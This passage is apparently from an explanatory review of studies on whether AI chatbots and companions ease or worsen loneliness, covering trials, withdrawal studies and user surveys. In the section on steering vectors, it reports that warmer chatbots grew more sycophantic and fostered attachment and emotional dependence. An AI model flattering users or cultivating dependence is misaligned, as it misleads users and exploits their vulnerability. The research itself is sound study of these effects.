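The chatbot, Sam, expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of sympathy does not explain its failure. Students in both groups exchanged about eight to ten messages a day, but they showed much less empathy towards Sam than towards a fellow student. Li suggests that people feel less lonely when they can give support as well as receive it, because giving makes them feel that they matter.

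That explanation is plausible, but the trial did not isolate it. Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that the human pairs met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting. A fellow student could also suggest lunch or a study group, and a third of the students with human partners exchanged contact details at the end. Some may have become less lonely because they had made a friend, regardless of who had comforted whom. Researchers could separate these explanations by pairing some students with a human they can never meet, or with a chatbot that asks them for support.

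### How comparisons and timing change the result

De Freitas and colleagues found that an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as a person did, while Li and her colleagues found that only a person reduced it. Much of this apparent conflict comes from when the researchers measured loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues asked how people felt within minutes of a chat. Li's team asked at the end of two weeks, when any relief from a single conversation would probably have faded. Both results would make sense if talking to a chatbot reliably made people feel better for the next hour but not for the rest of the day.

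The human partners also differed. In the 15-minute experiment, the partner was a stranger, and contact ended when the time ran out. In the student trial, the partner was someone at the same university who was going through the same upheaval and was still there the next day. A human relationship can develop more over two weeks than in a single chat, so a longer trial gives the human partner more chance to outperform the chatbot.

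How good a chatbot looks also depends on the comparison condition, and it looks worst when compared with a potential friend. It looks best compared with sitting alone with no device for 15 minutes, but that raised loneliness by 5 points, so almost any activity would look good beside it. Writing a sentence in a journal is closer to a neutral task.

The right comparison depends on what the user would otherwise be doing. Without Sam, a student in a hall of residence may well talk to the person next door, while a housebound widower may watch television. Elizabeth Dunn, senior author on the student trial, told UBC that AI companions might be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults. Her team's results don't rule that out, since the students had plenty of other people to meet.

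### Three weeks with Replika

Li's team built its own chatbot, which leaves open whether a commercial companion would do better. Guingrich and Graziano tested Replika in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025). They assigned people either to chat with it every day for three weeks or to play word games, and monitored them to make sure they did.

According to the summary by De Freitas, the trial had 183 participants, and Replika had no overall effect on their loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. Word games are a sensible comparison because they take up time and give some enjoyment but offer no conversation. The trial was small enough that it would probably have missed an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the size of the daily relief in the week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues. Its result makes a large average benefit or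 harm over three weeks unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

People who wanted more social connection tended to see more human qualities in Replika. Those who saw more human qualities in it reported larger effects on their dealings with other people, but the word-game players showed no such pattern. This may mean Replika affects some users and not others. But the researchers could not assign people to see it as human, so those who did may have differed in other ways.

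Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. Li's students also showed little interest in continuing to chat with Sam, and were more likely to keep texting a human partner. These results count against the idea that almost anyone who tries a companion will get hooked. They are weaker evidence about people who download one because they want a relationship.

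### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In the largest trial of ChatGPT, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*). Participants exchanged over 300,000 messages with the chatbot.

The researchers assigned each person to one of three ways of talking to ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or about whatever they liked). This gave nine conditions, with about 109 people in each. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

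None of the assigned conditions significantly affected these outcomes, even though people and the chatbot talked differently across conditions. On this evidence, a company could not expect to reduce dependence much within a month just by replacing an engaging voice with text or steering people away from personal topics.

The trial cannot show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it, because every participant had a chatbot. On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end than at the start. ChatGPT may have helped, but De Freitas and colleagues saw loneliness decline even in people who only answered questions about it.

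### Chosen use inside a randomised trial

The result that attracted the most attention was that participants who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use, regardless of their assigned condition. The researchers did not assign the amount of use; participants decided how long to talk.

The comparison between heavy and light users is a correlation, as it would be in a survey. Participants were randomly assigned to text or voice, but they chose how long to talk, and people who talk to a chatbot for twenty minutes may differ from the rest in many ways.

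Suppose a participant's flatmate moves out in the second week. She is lonely in the evenings and starts talking to ChatGPT for twenty minutes a day instead of five. At the end of the month she counts as a heavy user with a high loneliness score, even if the conversations helped. Another participant may talk to it for twenty minutes a day and stop phoning his sister, so that the chatbot makes him lonelier. Both would add to the correlation between heavy use and loneliness.

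The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which removes part of the problem. The adjustment can't account for changes during the study, such as a flatmate moving out, and it works imperfectly if the questionnaire measured initial loneliness imperfectly. Use was also modest. People spent a little over five minutes a day with ChatGPT on average, and even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour.

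To find out whether heavier use causes harm, researchers would have to assign how much each person uses the chatbot. They could ask some people to talk to it for five minutes a day and others for an hour, then compare the two groups as assigned, including people who ignored the instruction. Dropping those people would reintroduce self-selection.

Some news coverage described the correlation as an effect. Engadget's *Joint studies from OpenAI and MIT found links between loneliness and ChatGPT* said that higher use "led to" more loneliness and less socialising. Fortune (2025) said more accurately that frequent use "may be linked to" loneliness, but its headline suggested ChatGPT might be making frequent users lonelier. Both covered the trial together with OpenAI's separate analysis of ChatGPT conversations, making it harder for readers to tell which findings came from an experiment. In an article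 that MIT Media Lab posted, Fang warned against concluding that more use will necessarily harm people, and noted that the trial had no group without a chatbot.

A revision to the paper caused further confusion. The first version reported that voice chatbots seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but that the advantage shrank among heavy users. The later version reports no significant effects of the conditions. 404 Media still quoted the earlier version in its article on Li's trial. The original claim about heavy users also relied partly on a self-selected comparison, because people who become heavy users of a voice chatbot may differ from those who become heavy users of a text one.

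### Making a chatbot seek a relationship

Fang and colleagues varied the voice and the topic, while Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied relationship-seeking, or how strongly the chatbot tried to form a bond. Relationship-seeking behaviour included expressing emotions, claiming to have lived through things, sharing personal details and showing investment in the user. They assigned 2,026 UK adults, chosen to resemble the national population, to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

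The researchers controlled this behaviour by changing the internal calculations of the model, Meta's Llama 3.1. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents the text as long lists of numbers. Kirk and colleagues trained another list, called a steering vector, on thousands of pairs of replies, one warm and one reserved. Adding the vector to the numbers at one layer made warm replies more likely, and subtracting it made reserved ones more likely.

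If *h* stands for the model's numbers and *v* for the steering vector, the adjusted numbers are *h* + λ*v*, where λ sets the strength and direction of the adjustment. The researchers used five values of λ, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the model's normal behaviour) to +1 (very warm). Written instructions would have been simpler, but users can override them. In simulated conversations, a request to be less friendly largely undid the written instructions but hardly changed the steered model.

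The trial also assigned half the participants to discuss emotional and personal topics and the other half to discuss UK politics, with a chatbot that either could or could not draw on earlier conversations. The differences below compare people who had either of the two warm versions with people who had either of the two cold ones, in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference with a relationship-seeking chatbot |
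|---|---|
| Feeling connected to and understood by the AI | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Wish to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 points |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.5 points |
| Emotional health (depression, anxiety and wellbeing) | −0.02 standard deviations, not significant |
| Social health (loneliness and social connection) | +0.05 standard deviations, not significant |

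Warmer chatbots made people more attached and left their psychological health about the same. These are effects of what the researchers assigned, unlike the findings on heavy use of ChatGPT. The trial had enough participants to measure the average effect on health quite precisely. The plausible range was −0.10 to +0.06 standard deviations for emotional health and −0.04 to +0.13 for social health, so a large average change in either direction is unlikely over a month.

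Attachment peaked at a moderate dose of warmth, around λ = 0.5, and people reacted less well to the warmest version. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had increased. The median 2025 model corresponded to a dose of 0.27, so ordinary chatbots were moving towards the level that produced the most attachment.

Raising λ made the model more sycophantic as well as warmer. In tests outside the trial, its sycophancy score rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = +1.5. People may have grown attached partly because the warmer versions agreed with them. The trial cannot separate the effect of warmth from the effect of agreement, and a company might be able to make a chatbot warm without making it so agreeable.

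### Wanting more of a chatbot while enjoying it less

After the first conversation, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as participants grew a little tired of the warm versions and a little fonder of the cold ones. The warm versions also lifted people's mood slightly straight after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the month.

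Sadness at the end of conversations rose over the same period, by about 2 points a week across all versions and faster with the warm ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues compare falling enjoyment and rising attachment to an early stage of dependence, in which someone wants something more while liking it less.

The researchers found this pattern in 23% of participants. They sorted everyone into four groups by whether their enjoyment and their sadness rose or fell, so a slight change in each could place a person in the group of concern. About a quarter of people would have landed there if the two trends had been random and unrelated, so the 23% should not be read as a rate of dependence. The comparison between versions is more informative because participants were randomly assigned to them. For every 20 people who had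 a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern.

The researchers also measured behavior by letting participants spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. In a separate study of 1,506 people who each had only one conversation, 28% did. But people with warm chatbots were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones, perhaps because some were curious how the coldest version would respond. The goodbyes are therefore better evidence that repeated contact builds attachment than that warmth does. Even the effect of repeated contact is uncertain, because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

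It is also unclear whether this kind of attachment would keep people using a chatbot. Kirk and colleagues asked participants whether they intended to seek AI companionship, while participants in the trials of Sam and Replika could continue using the chatbot and mostly showed little interest. Someone can feel briefly sad when a month of conversations ends and never think of the chatbot again, which is much milder than emotional dependence.

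### Emotional conversations and politics

Kirk and colleagues found that after a month, people who had discussed emotional matters with the chatbot had slightly worse emotional health than people who had discussed politics. The difference was 0.09 standard deviations, well below the usual threshold for a small effect. The group that discussed emotional matters also relied on the chatbot more, by 7 points in the first week and 10 in the fourth.

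The people who had emotional conversations showed no difference in emotional health from those whose only conversation had been a month earlier. The people who talked about politics had improved by 0.16 standard deviations. This suggests that emotional conversations did no direct harm, but that people would have gained more from spending the time on something else.

There is no obvious reason why discussing UK policy every day should make people feel better, and the comparison between the two studies again lacks random assignment. The political conversations may have been more interesting, or the people who stayed for the whole month may have differed from those who had one conversation. The result is worth replicating before anyone bases advice on it. It does suggest that talking about one's feelings with a general-purpose chatbot every day is not an effective treatment for low mood, though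 the researchers did not test chatbots designed for therapy.

### Limits of the trials

The longest of these trials lasted four weeks, and most participants talked to a chatbot for 5 to 15 minutes a day. Some companion users talk for hours and keep the same companion for years. Social displacement could be too slow to show up in a month, since a friendship may lapse only after many unanswered invitations. A benefit that depends on practising conversation could take just as long to appear.

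The models used in these experiments are also becoming outdated. De Freitas and colleagues began with a version of GPT-3 and moved to GPT-4, Li's team used GPT-4o mini, and Kirk and colleagues needed a model whose internal workings they could alter, which ruled out the leading commercial systems. Newer chatbots remember more and converse more naturally, so they might give more relief, or create stronger attachment, than the trials found. But better conversation would not necessarily help if Li is right that people need to give support, because Sam's weakness was not a lack of fluency or empathy.

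Few participants were severely isolated. Petrova reports that the average student in Li's trial rarely felt deeply lonely, so there was limited room for improvement. Kirk and colleagues examined people who started the month with worse social health. These people found the chatbots less engaging than others did, but more of them wanted AI companionship afterwards. This association with a trait people brought to the trial does not show whether a companion would help or harm someone who has nobody else to talk to.

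Average effects are also little help in detecting rare, severe harm. If a chatbot triggered a crisis in one user in 10,000, a trial of 2,000 people would probably contain no such case. Researchers also screen and monitor participants, which makes a crisis less likely than it would be for someone using a companion unsupervised. None of these trials focused on people under 18, who are the subject of much of the public concern.

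Most importantly, the researchers chose who would use a chatbot and paid them to do so. Many participants would never have sought one out, and some people who rely on a companion might never join a trial that could assign them to keep a journal instead. Assigning use shows what happens when a typical person tries a chatbot, which helps in judging a product that schools or health services might hand out. It is a poor guide to the effects on people who already use a chatbot regularly. Taking the chatbot away is a more informative experiment for that group.

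## What happens when people lose access to AI

Regular ChatGPT users became slightly less lonely in the one large trial that took AI assistants away from them. But when companies change or shut down AI companions, many users describe grief.

### Why researchers take a technology away

When regular chatbot users stop, researchers can see whether the habit had been crowding out other things, such as phone calls and favours. Researchers first used this method on social media. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) found that people who gave up Facebook for four weeks spent more time with family and friends, watched more television alone, and reported better wellbeing. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), a much larger trial, compared six weeks away from either platform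 with one week away. Both groups had to quit, so everyone knew the study was about quitting, and only the length of the break and the payment differed. The longer break from Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations.

### Two weeks without AI assistants

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, used the same design with 625 Americans who spent at least 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. Between May and July 2026, they randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT history, which would show messages sent from a phone.

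Few of these people used AI for company. About 84% used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and a fifth had never used AI for social purposes. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the collected conversations. The trial therefore mainly tests whether handing everyday tasks to AI affects people's social lives. The companion trials could not show this.

The table shows how much more the two-week group changed than the one-day group, in standard deviations.

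| Outcome | Difference for the two-week group | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | Yes |
| Feeling supported by other people | +0.10 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | No |
| Social interactions each day | +0.15 | Yes |
| Time spent socialising each day | +0.13 | No |
| Time spent working each day | −0.05 | No |
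| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 | Yes |

Mood and broader wellbeing did not change significantly. People apparently did not socialise at the expense of work, and their working day was not noticeably longer without AI. The result for time spent socialising is less clear than the paper's abstract suggests. The average difference between the groups over the two weeks could have been due to chance, but the gap grew significantly from day to day. People may have been slowly rebuilding a habit of seeing others, but only a longer trial could show this.

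### Asking people instead of AI

At the end, Zhao and colleagues asked the two-week group how their social interactions had changed and used software to sort the answers by theme. About 42% described an improvement, another 42% little or no change, and 9% a mixed or negative change.

Some participants (7.7%) said they had turned to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. For instance, they asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. People may lose such small exchanges when they hand everyday tasks to AI.

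Other answers suggest different causes. In 18.8% of them, people described seeking more contact in general, such as staying longer in conversations. Another 9.2% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions from using their devices less, and 8.5% felt more present or genuine with others. A break from any absorbing website might have had the same effects. The 7.7% figure probably understates how many people redirected requests, because the researchers asked about social life in general and some people would not have thought to mention asking someone for a recipe. But it doesn't show how much of the effect came from asking people for help and how much from looking at a screen less.

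The researchers also tested whether changes in social life accounted for the fall in loneliness. People who were socialising more, or enjoying it more, after one week tended to be less lonely at the end, and both factors explained part of the difference between the groups. This result is only suggestive, because the researchers had not committed to the analysis in advance and did not assign anyone to see friends.

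### Why years of use may matter more than minutes

Zhao and colleagues found that the effect of stopping on loneliness was unrelated to how many minutes a day people had been using AI. If time spent with a chatbot makes people lonely, the heaviest users should have gained most from stopping. The result therefore fits poorly with one interpretation of the four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, that heavy use itself makes people lonelier.

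People with older ChatGPT accounts benefited more from the break. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time, so giving it up changes more of their day. For example, someone who has asked ChatGPT about every household repair for three years may have stopped ringing her father about them, even if each question takes only a minute.

That explanation is plausible, but people chose when to open an account. Early adopters may differ in their jobs, age or living arrangements, and any of these could affect how they respond to a break. The finding on daily minutes relies on people's estimates of their own use. The trial also excluded anyone below 15 minutes a day, so it cannot show how light users would respond.

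### What a tenth of a standard deviation means

For one person, the effect on loneliness is small. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who started out lonelier than half of users would end up lonelier than about 46% of them. A randomly chosen person from the two-week group would be less lonely than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the break had no effect.

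Small shifts in loneliness can matter more across a large population. Suppose that the loneliest 10% of users are lonely enough to worry a doctor, and that everyone's loneliness score falls by 0.10 standard deviations. The share of users who are that lonely would drop from 10% to about 8.4%, or roughly 160,000 fewer people among 10 million users.

The calculation assumes that everyone shifts by the same amount, but the participants' own accounts make this doubtful. If most of the benefit went to people who were only mildly lonely, far fewer would cross the threshold. The calculation also assumes that an effect measured over two weeks in people who agreed to stop would hold for millions who had not agreed to.

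Psychological interventions offer a rough comparison. Allcott and colleagues cite an analysis of 419 trials in which treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness improved wellbeing by 0.27 standard deviations on average. Wellbeing and loneliness are different outcomes, but by that standard a break from AI appears to be a weak treatment. Its effect is more useful as a clue to what everyday AI use displaces.

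### How much weight the trial can bear

All participants in the trial knew whether they had given up AI for one day or two weeks, and nearly all the outcomes were self-reported. Participants who went two weeks without ChatGPT may have expected to feel more connected and answered accordingly. The one-day comparison group reduces this problem but does not remove it. However, a general wish to report benefits should also have raised ratings of mood and wellbeing, which hardly changed.

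The trial also probably underrepresents the most dependent users, because all the participants had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week. People who could not do their jobs or face an evening without it probably never enrolled.

Many people dropped out, especially from the one-day group. The final survey of the two-week period reached 74% of that group, compared with 86% of the group that gave up AI for 14 days. In the social media trial by Allcott and colleagues, the gap between groups was about two percentage points. The AI trial would exaggerate the benefit of a break if the people who left the one-day group were happier with their social lives than those who stayed, and understate it if they were lonelier. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for the uneven dropout, but they could adjust only for traits they had measured.

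The follow-up two weeks later reached 442 of the original 625 people. The effect appeared to grow from 0.10 to 0.16, but the growth may not be real because both figures are imprecise and come from different statistical models. It is unclear why the effect lasted. People in the two-week group said they were still using AI less, but among the 326 who shared their ChatGPT records, use did not differ significantly between the groups. The effect could have lasted because people kept up friendships they had renewed during the break, or because they still believed the break had been good for them.

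The researchers chose a sample size to detect an effect of 0.3, three times the one they found. Repeated surveys added precision, but when a trial detects an effect much smaller than it was designed for, the estimate is often too large. They also changed their planned statistical model, and report that the original gives similar results. About a fifth of the two-week participants who finished broke the rules at least once, which would tend to reduce the measured effect. OpenAI helped fund participants' payments but had no role in the design or analysis.

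Even a perfect trial of this kind would not show what happens when people first adopt AI. People who lose access may see more of the friends they turn to for help instead, but it does not follow that adopting AI had made them lose those friendships. Each participant also stopped alone, while friends and colleagues kept using chatbots. If everyone stopped, people would both make and receive more requests for help, and some might enjoy being needed while others might find it a nuisance.

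### When a company changes or closes a companion

Outside trials, people usually lose an AI system because its maker changes it. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 such events on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. In 11 of them, a company closed a service or withdrew a character or model. In most of the others, it limited how much people could chat or what they could chat about, or changed the underlying model. Safety or legal compliance was a reason for half of the events, so measures meant to protect users can also take away something they value, as when Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat.

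For 19 of the events, Do and colleagues analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each event to 14 days after it. Software flagged language typical of anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts and other kinds of distress. To allow for wider trends, the researchers tracked the same kinds of language in forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa.

After a typical change, the odds of a post containing anxious language rose by 10%, stressed language by 6% and suicidal language by 12%. These are relative increases, so if 10 in every 1,000 posts had contained suicidal language before the change, about 11 would have afterwards. The estimate for suicidal language is uncertain enough that there may have been no increase.

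Reactions were worse when a change removed something users relied on to maintain the relationship, such as a specific model or intimate conversation. After these changes, the odds of suicidal language rose a further 46% and the odds of lonely language a further 35%, compared with milder changes. Lonely language also increased more when the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export old conversations or keep using the previous version. Companies offered such help in only eight of the 30 cases.

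These figures describe what people post, which can change even if nobody's mental health does. Upset users may have more reason to post after a change than contented ones. Software that looks for suicidal language may also wrongly flag a post in which a user says the company has killed her companion. Most events were included only if users had visibly objected, so quiet updates are missing. The study is good evidence that these communities become more distressed, but it cannot show how many users do.

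### Replika in 2023

The best-documented case began on 3 February 2023. Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data because of reports that minors could see sexual content. Replika removed erotic role play for users everywhere, and companions that had flirted the day before answered "let's change the subject". Seven weeks later, the company let people who had joined before February switch back to the earlier version.

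De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, compared 12,793 posts in Replika forums from before and after the update. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. In total, 4 posts mentioned mental health problems before the update (0.13%) and 63 did after it (0.65%). Moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. Anger at the company was more common than mentions of mental health problems, as 321 posts mentioned refunds.

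In a separate survey, the researchers asked 120 Replika users to imagine permanently losing various things and to rate how much they would mourn each one, from 0 to 100. Their ratings were 64 for Replika, 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet. These users were probably more devoted than most, because Replika's chief executive had helped to recruit them through the company's own channels. People also often misjudge how they will feel.

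The researchers also ran an experiment with 320 users of various companion apps, most of whom thought of their companion as a friend. Those who imagined an update that made the companion cold and distant scored 51 on mourning, compared with 8 for those who imagined no change in its behaviour. The score was 39 when the imagined company also offered a way to restore the old version. Unlike the forum posts, this comparison is randomised, but the loss is hypothetical.

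Being able to restore a lost companion may not help everyone. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) analysed about 800 posts from five Reddit communities and found that people who believed a companion could be recovered often got stuck trying to restore it. One person kept feeding old conversations into new systems and called the result a "cyclical sequence of pain". The two findings are compatible if a working button that restores the companion brings relief, while only hoping to recover it prolongs the distress.

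### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Protests led it to bring GPT-4o back as an option within days. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English #keep4o posts from those days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks, and some did both. Many users also objected to having no say, including one who wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

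The posts came from only 381 accounts, all using a protest hashtag, so the 27% is not an estimate of the share of ChatGPT users who were attached to GPT-4o. Comments collected in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) range from a Japanese user's account of crying all morning to an English speaker's view that the new model was better at some tasks and worse at others.

The protests resumed in early 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would end API access to GPT-4o in February, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorts about 57,400 posts from the movement by theme. Posts about people's experiences with GPT-4o and posts about OpenAI's response and trustworthiness each made up roughly 15%. For many protesters, then, the dispute was as much about how OpenAI treated its customers as about losing a companion.

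### How a break can help and a loss can hurt

Most people in the trial by Zhao and colleagues had used ChatGPT as a tool, so they gave up something different from what Replika users lost. The trial participants had also agreed to the break, were paid for it and knew they could use ChatGPT again afterward. Replika users in February 2023 had no warning that their companions would change and didn't know whether the change would ever be reversed.

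How people react also seems to depend on how they think of the system. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found intense grief mostly among users who gave their companion a name and spoke of it as a partner or friend. Those who described it more as a product tended to be annoyed by the disruption. By that account, two weeks without an AI assistant would be an inconvenience for most of Zhao's participants, and the extra contact with people could outweigh it.

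The two kinds of study also differ in whose experiences they include. Forum posts come only from people who chose to write them, while a trial averages over all its participants and could find an overall benefit even if a few people were badly hurt.

Both reactions can occur in one person. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote a married father who had spent more and more time role-playing as a prince with a devoted female knight. He deleted the app because he loved his family. Afterwards he wrote, "I know she was just lines of code", but said he felt broken. His grief does not show that the app had been good for him, since people can also mourn a marriage that made them unhappy. The grief could still be real even if deleting the app gave him more time with his children.

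Researchers have not yet randomly assigned people with a close AI companion to take a break from it, and doing so would be ethically difficult if some of them might be at risk. The Reddit data offer only a hint about recovery. Stress faded slightly in the two weeks after a typical change, but the analysis by Do and colleagues ended there, too soon to show whether people went back to their friends, moved to another app or remained alone.

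## Surveys of users, at one time and over months

People who use chatbots mainly for company report lower wellbeing than people who use them for other purposes. Surveys that follow the same people for a year suggest that loneliness leads some people to chatbots and, less certainly, that using chatbots leaves people feeling more isolated. Unlike most participants in the trials, the people surveyed had chosen to use a chatbot, often for months or years, so cause and effect are harder to separate.

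### A survey of Character.AI users

In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for over a month and had talked to at least three of its characters. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2026. Participants rated six statements about life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, support from others and belonging, and their average rating was their wellbeing score. A group of 237 also donated their chats, about 465,000 messages in total.

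The researchers measured companionship use in three ways. When people had to pick one main purpose, only 11.8% chose companionship over entertainment, productivity or curiosity. But 51% used words such as "friend" or "partner" to describe their relationship with the chatbot they used most. Software also estimated what share of each person's donated chats involved companionship.

| Measure of companionship use | Difference in wellbeing | Plausible range |
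|---|---|---|
| Chose companionship as main purpose | −0.48 | −0.70 to −0.25 |
| Described the chatbot as a companion | −0.32 | −0.47 to −0.17 |
| Larger share of companionship chats (per standard deviation) | −0.27 | −0.46 to −0.09 |

The paper calls these figures standardised, but its models predict wellbeing scores of around 4.6, so the scores seem to be on the original seven-point scale. If so, people who used chatbots mainly for company scored about half a point lower than people who used them just as intensively for something else. The gap was smaller, at 0.22 points, in a model that adjusted for the number of close friends and relatives but not for how intensively people used chatbots.

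Overall, wellbeing was 0.27 points higher for each standard deviation increase in intensity of use. This is weak evidence that chatting more makes people happier. The intensity score measures more than time spent. It also includes whether people are proud to tell others that they use chatbots, and contented people may be more likely to agree with that. The association also disappeared in the analysis of donated chats.

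### Why people who confide more may feel worse

Self-disclosure means telling a conversation partner personal thoughts, feelings or experiences. Between people, it is usually associated with closeness and better wellbeing, but among those who used Character.AI mainly for company, it was associated with lower wellbeing. At an average level of disclosure, these users scored 0.28 points lower on wellbeing than other users. In the statistical model, the predicted gap is about 0.66 points for people one standard deviation above that average and essentially zero for people one standard deviation below it.

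Confiding in a chatbot might do harm if it replaces confiding in a person who could help. But people in trouble also have more to confide, and someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts was probably unhappy before the conversation began. Among the most personal conversations in the donated chats, 61% were about emotional distress, 18% about suicidal thoughts and 17.5% about substance use.

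Some of the apparent distress may also be fiction, because Character.AI users often role-play. The supplement to the published article, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), gives examples of each type of conversation. An example listed under emotional support describes a timid user seeking the strength to "carry on their legacy" during "an ongoing conflict", which sounds more like a fantasy story than the user's own troubles.

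The finding on disclosure also depends on how the researchers identified companionship users. It appeared when they used people's stated main purpose, which put only about 133 people in the companionship group, but it was not significant when they used the descriptions that half the sample gave. The same was true of their finding that the wellbeing gap was wider among intensive users.

### Users with few close relationships

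Participants also reported how many friends and relatives they could talk to about private matters. People with one standard deviation fewer of these confidants were about 3 percentage points more likely to use chatbots mainly for company, and people with fewer confidants also disclosed slightly more to chatbots. This fits the idea that people turn to chatbots for something missing elsewhere in their lives.

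However, the wellbeing gap associated with companionship use was not clearly larger or smaller among people with few close relationships. The estimated gap changed by only 0.07 points per standard deviation of network size, with a plausible range of −0.14 to 0.28. Further tests by Zhang and colleagues favoured no meaningful difference, but the range is also compatible with a modest one.

In the paper's figures, one standard deviation more intense use went with wellbeing about 0.36 points higher among people with small networks and 0.14 points higher among people with large ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) instead reports that intense use went with poor wellbeing among people with small networks. An earlier abstract by Zhang, Zhao and Hancock reported that the link between companionship use and low wellbeing was stronger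 among people without strong human support, but the later version does not repeat this claim.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the same result differently. They point out that having many close relationships made less difference to wellbeing among intensive users, and suggest that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefits of friendship. Alternatively, chatbots may help people most when they have few friends. Both interpretations fit the data, and a survey taken at one time cannot show which is correct.

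### Loneliness and chatbot use over twelve months

Following people over time at least shows which change came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that they ran four surveys, four months apart, and that 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four.

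In each survey, 26% to 30% of people had used a chatbot for social purposes in the previous four months. Social purposes included advice on life decisions as well as regular conversation and companionship. The study therefore mostly covers ordinary adults, few of whom are likely to have had a close relationship with an AI companion.

People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and greater social use predicted greater isolation in the next survey. These results suggest that isolation and social chatbot use reinforce each other.

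Folk and Dunn found both halves of the cycle only with their single-question measure of emotional isolation. With their broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

Dunn argues in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that social connection reflects a fairly stable view of oneself, which a few months of chatbot use would hardly change, while feelings of isolation shift more easily. This is a plausible explanation for the difference, but a result on only one of two measures could also be due to chance. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and caution against strong conclusions.

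### How a cross-lagged model works

Researchers often analyse repeated surveys like these with a cross-lagged model, which predicts each measure from the earlier values of both. If *C* is chatbot use and *L* is loneliness, the two equations are:

*C*(now) = *a* + *b* × *C*(before) + *c* × *L*(before) + error

*L*(now) = *d* + *e* × *L*(before) + *f* × *C*(before) + error

The numbers *b* and *e* show how far each measure persists from one survey to the next, and *a* and *d* are constants. The numbers of interest are *c* and *f*. If *c* is positive, lonelier people later use chatbots more than their earlier use would predict. If *f* is positive, heavier users later become lonelier than their earlier loneliness would predict.

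A positive *f* can appear even if chatbots have no effect on loneliness, because a single survey captures how people feel at that moment, which may differ from how they usually feel. A man who is lonely most of the year may answer during a good week. His heavy chatbot use is then a clue to the usual loneliness that his answer missed, so it helps predict how lonely he will be at the next survey.

### An invented example of a false effect

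In an invented population of 1,000 people, half are isolated and half are well connected, and their circumstances never change. In any survey, each isolated person has an 80% chance of being lonely and, separately, an 80% chance of using a chatbot. For each connected person, both chances are 20%. The chatbots have no effect on anyone.

| In the first survey | People | Lonely in the second survey |
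|---|---|---|
| Lonely, used a chatbot | 340 | 260 (76%) |
| Lonely, did not use one | 160 | 80 (50%) |
| Not lonely, used a chatbot | 160 | 80 (50%) |
| Not lonely, did not use one | 340 | 80 (24%) |

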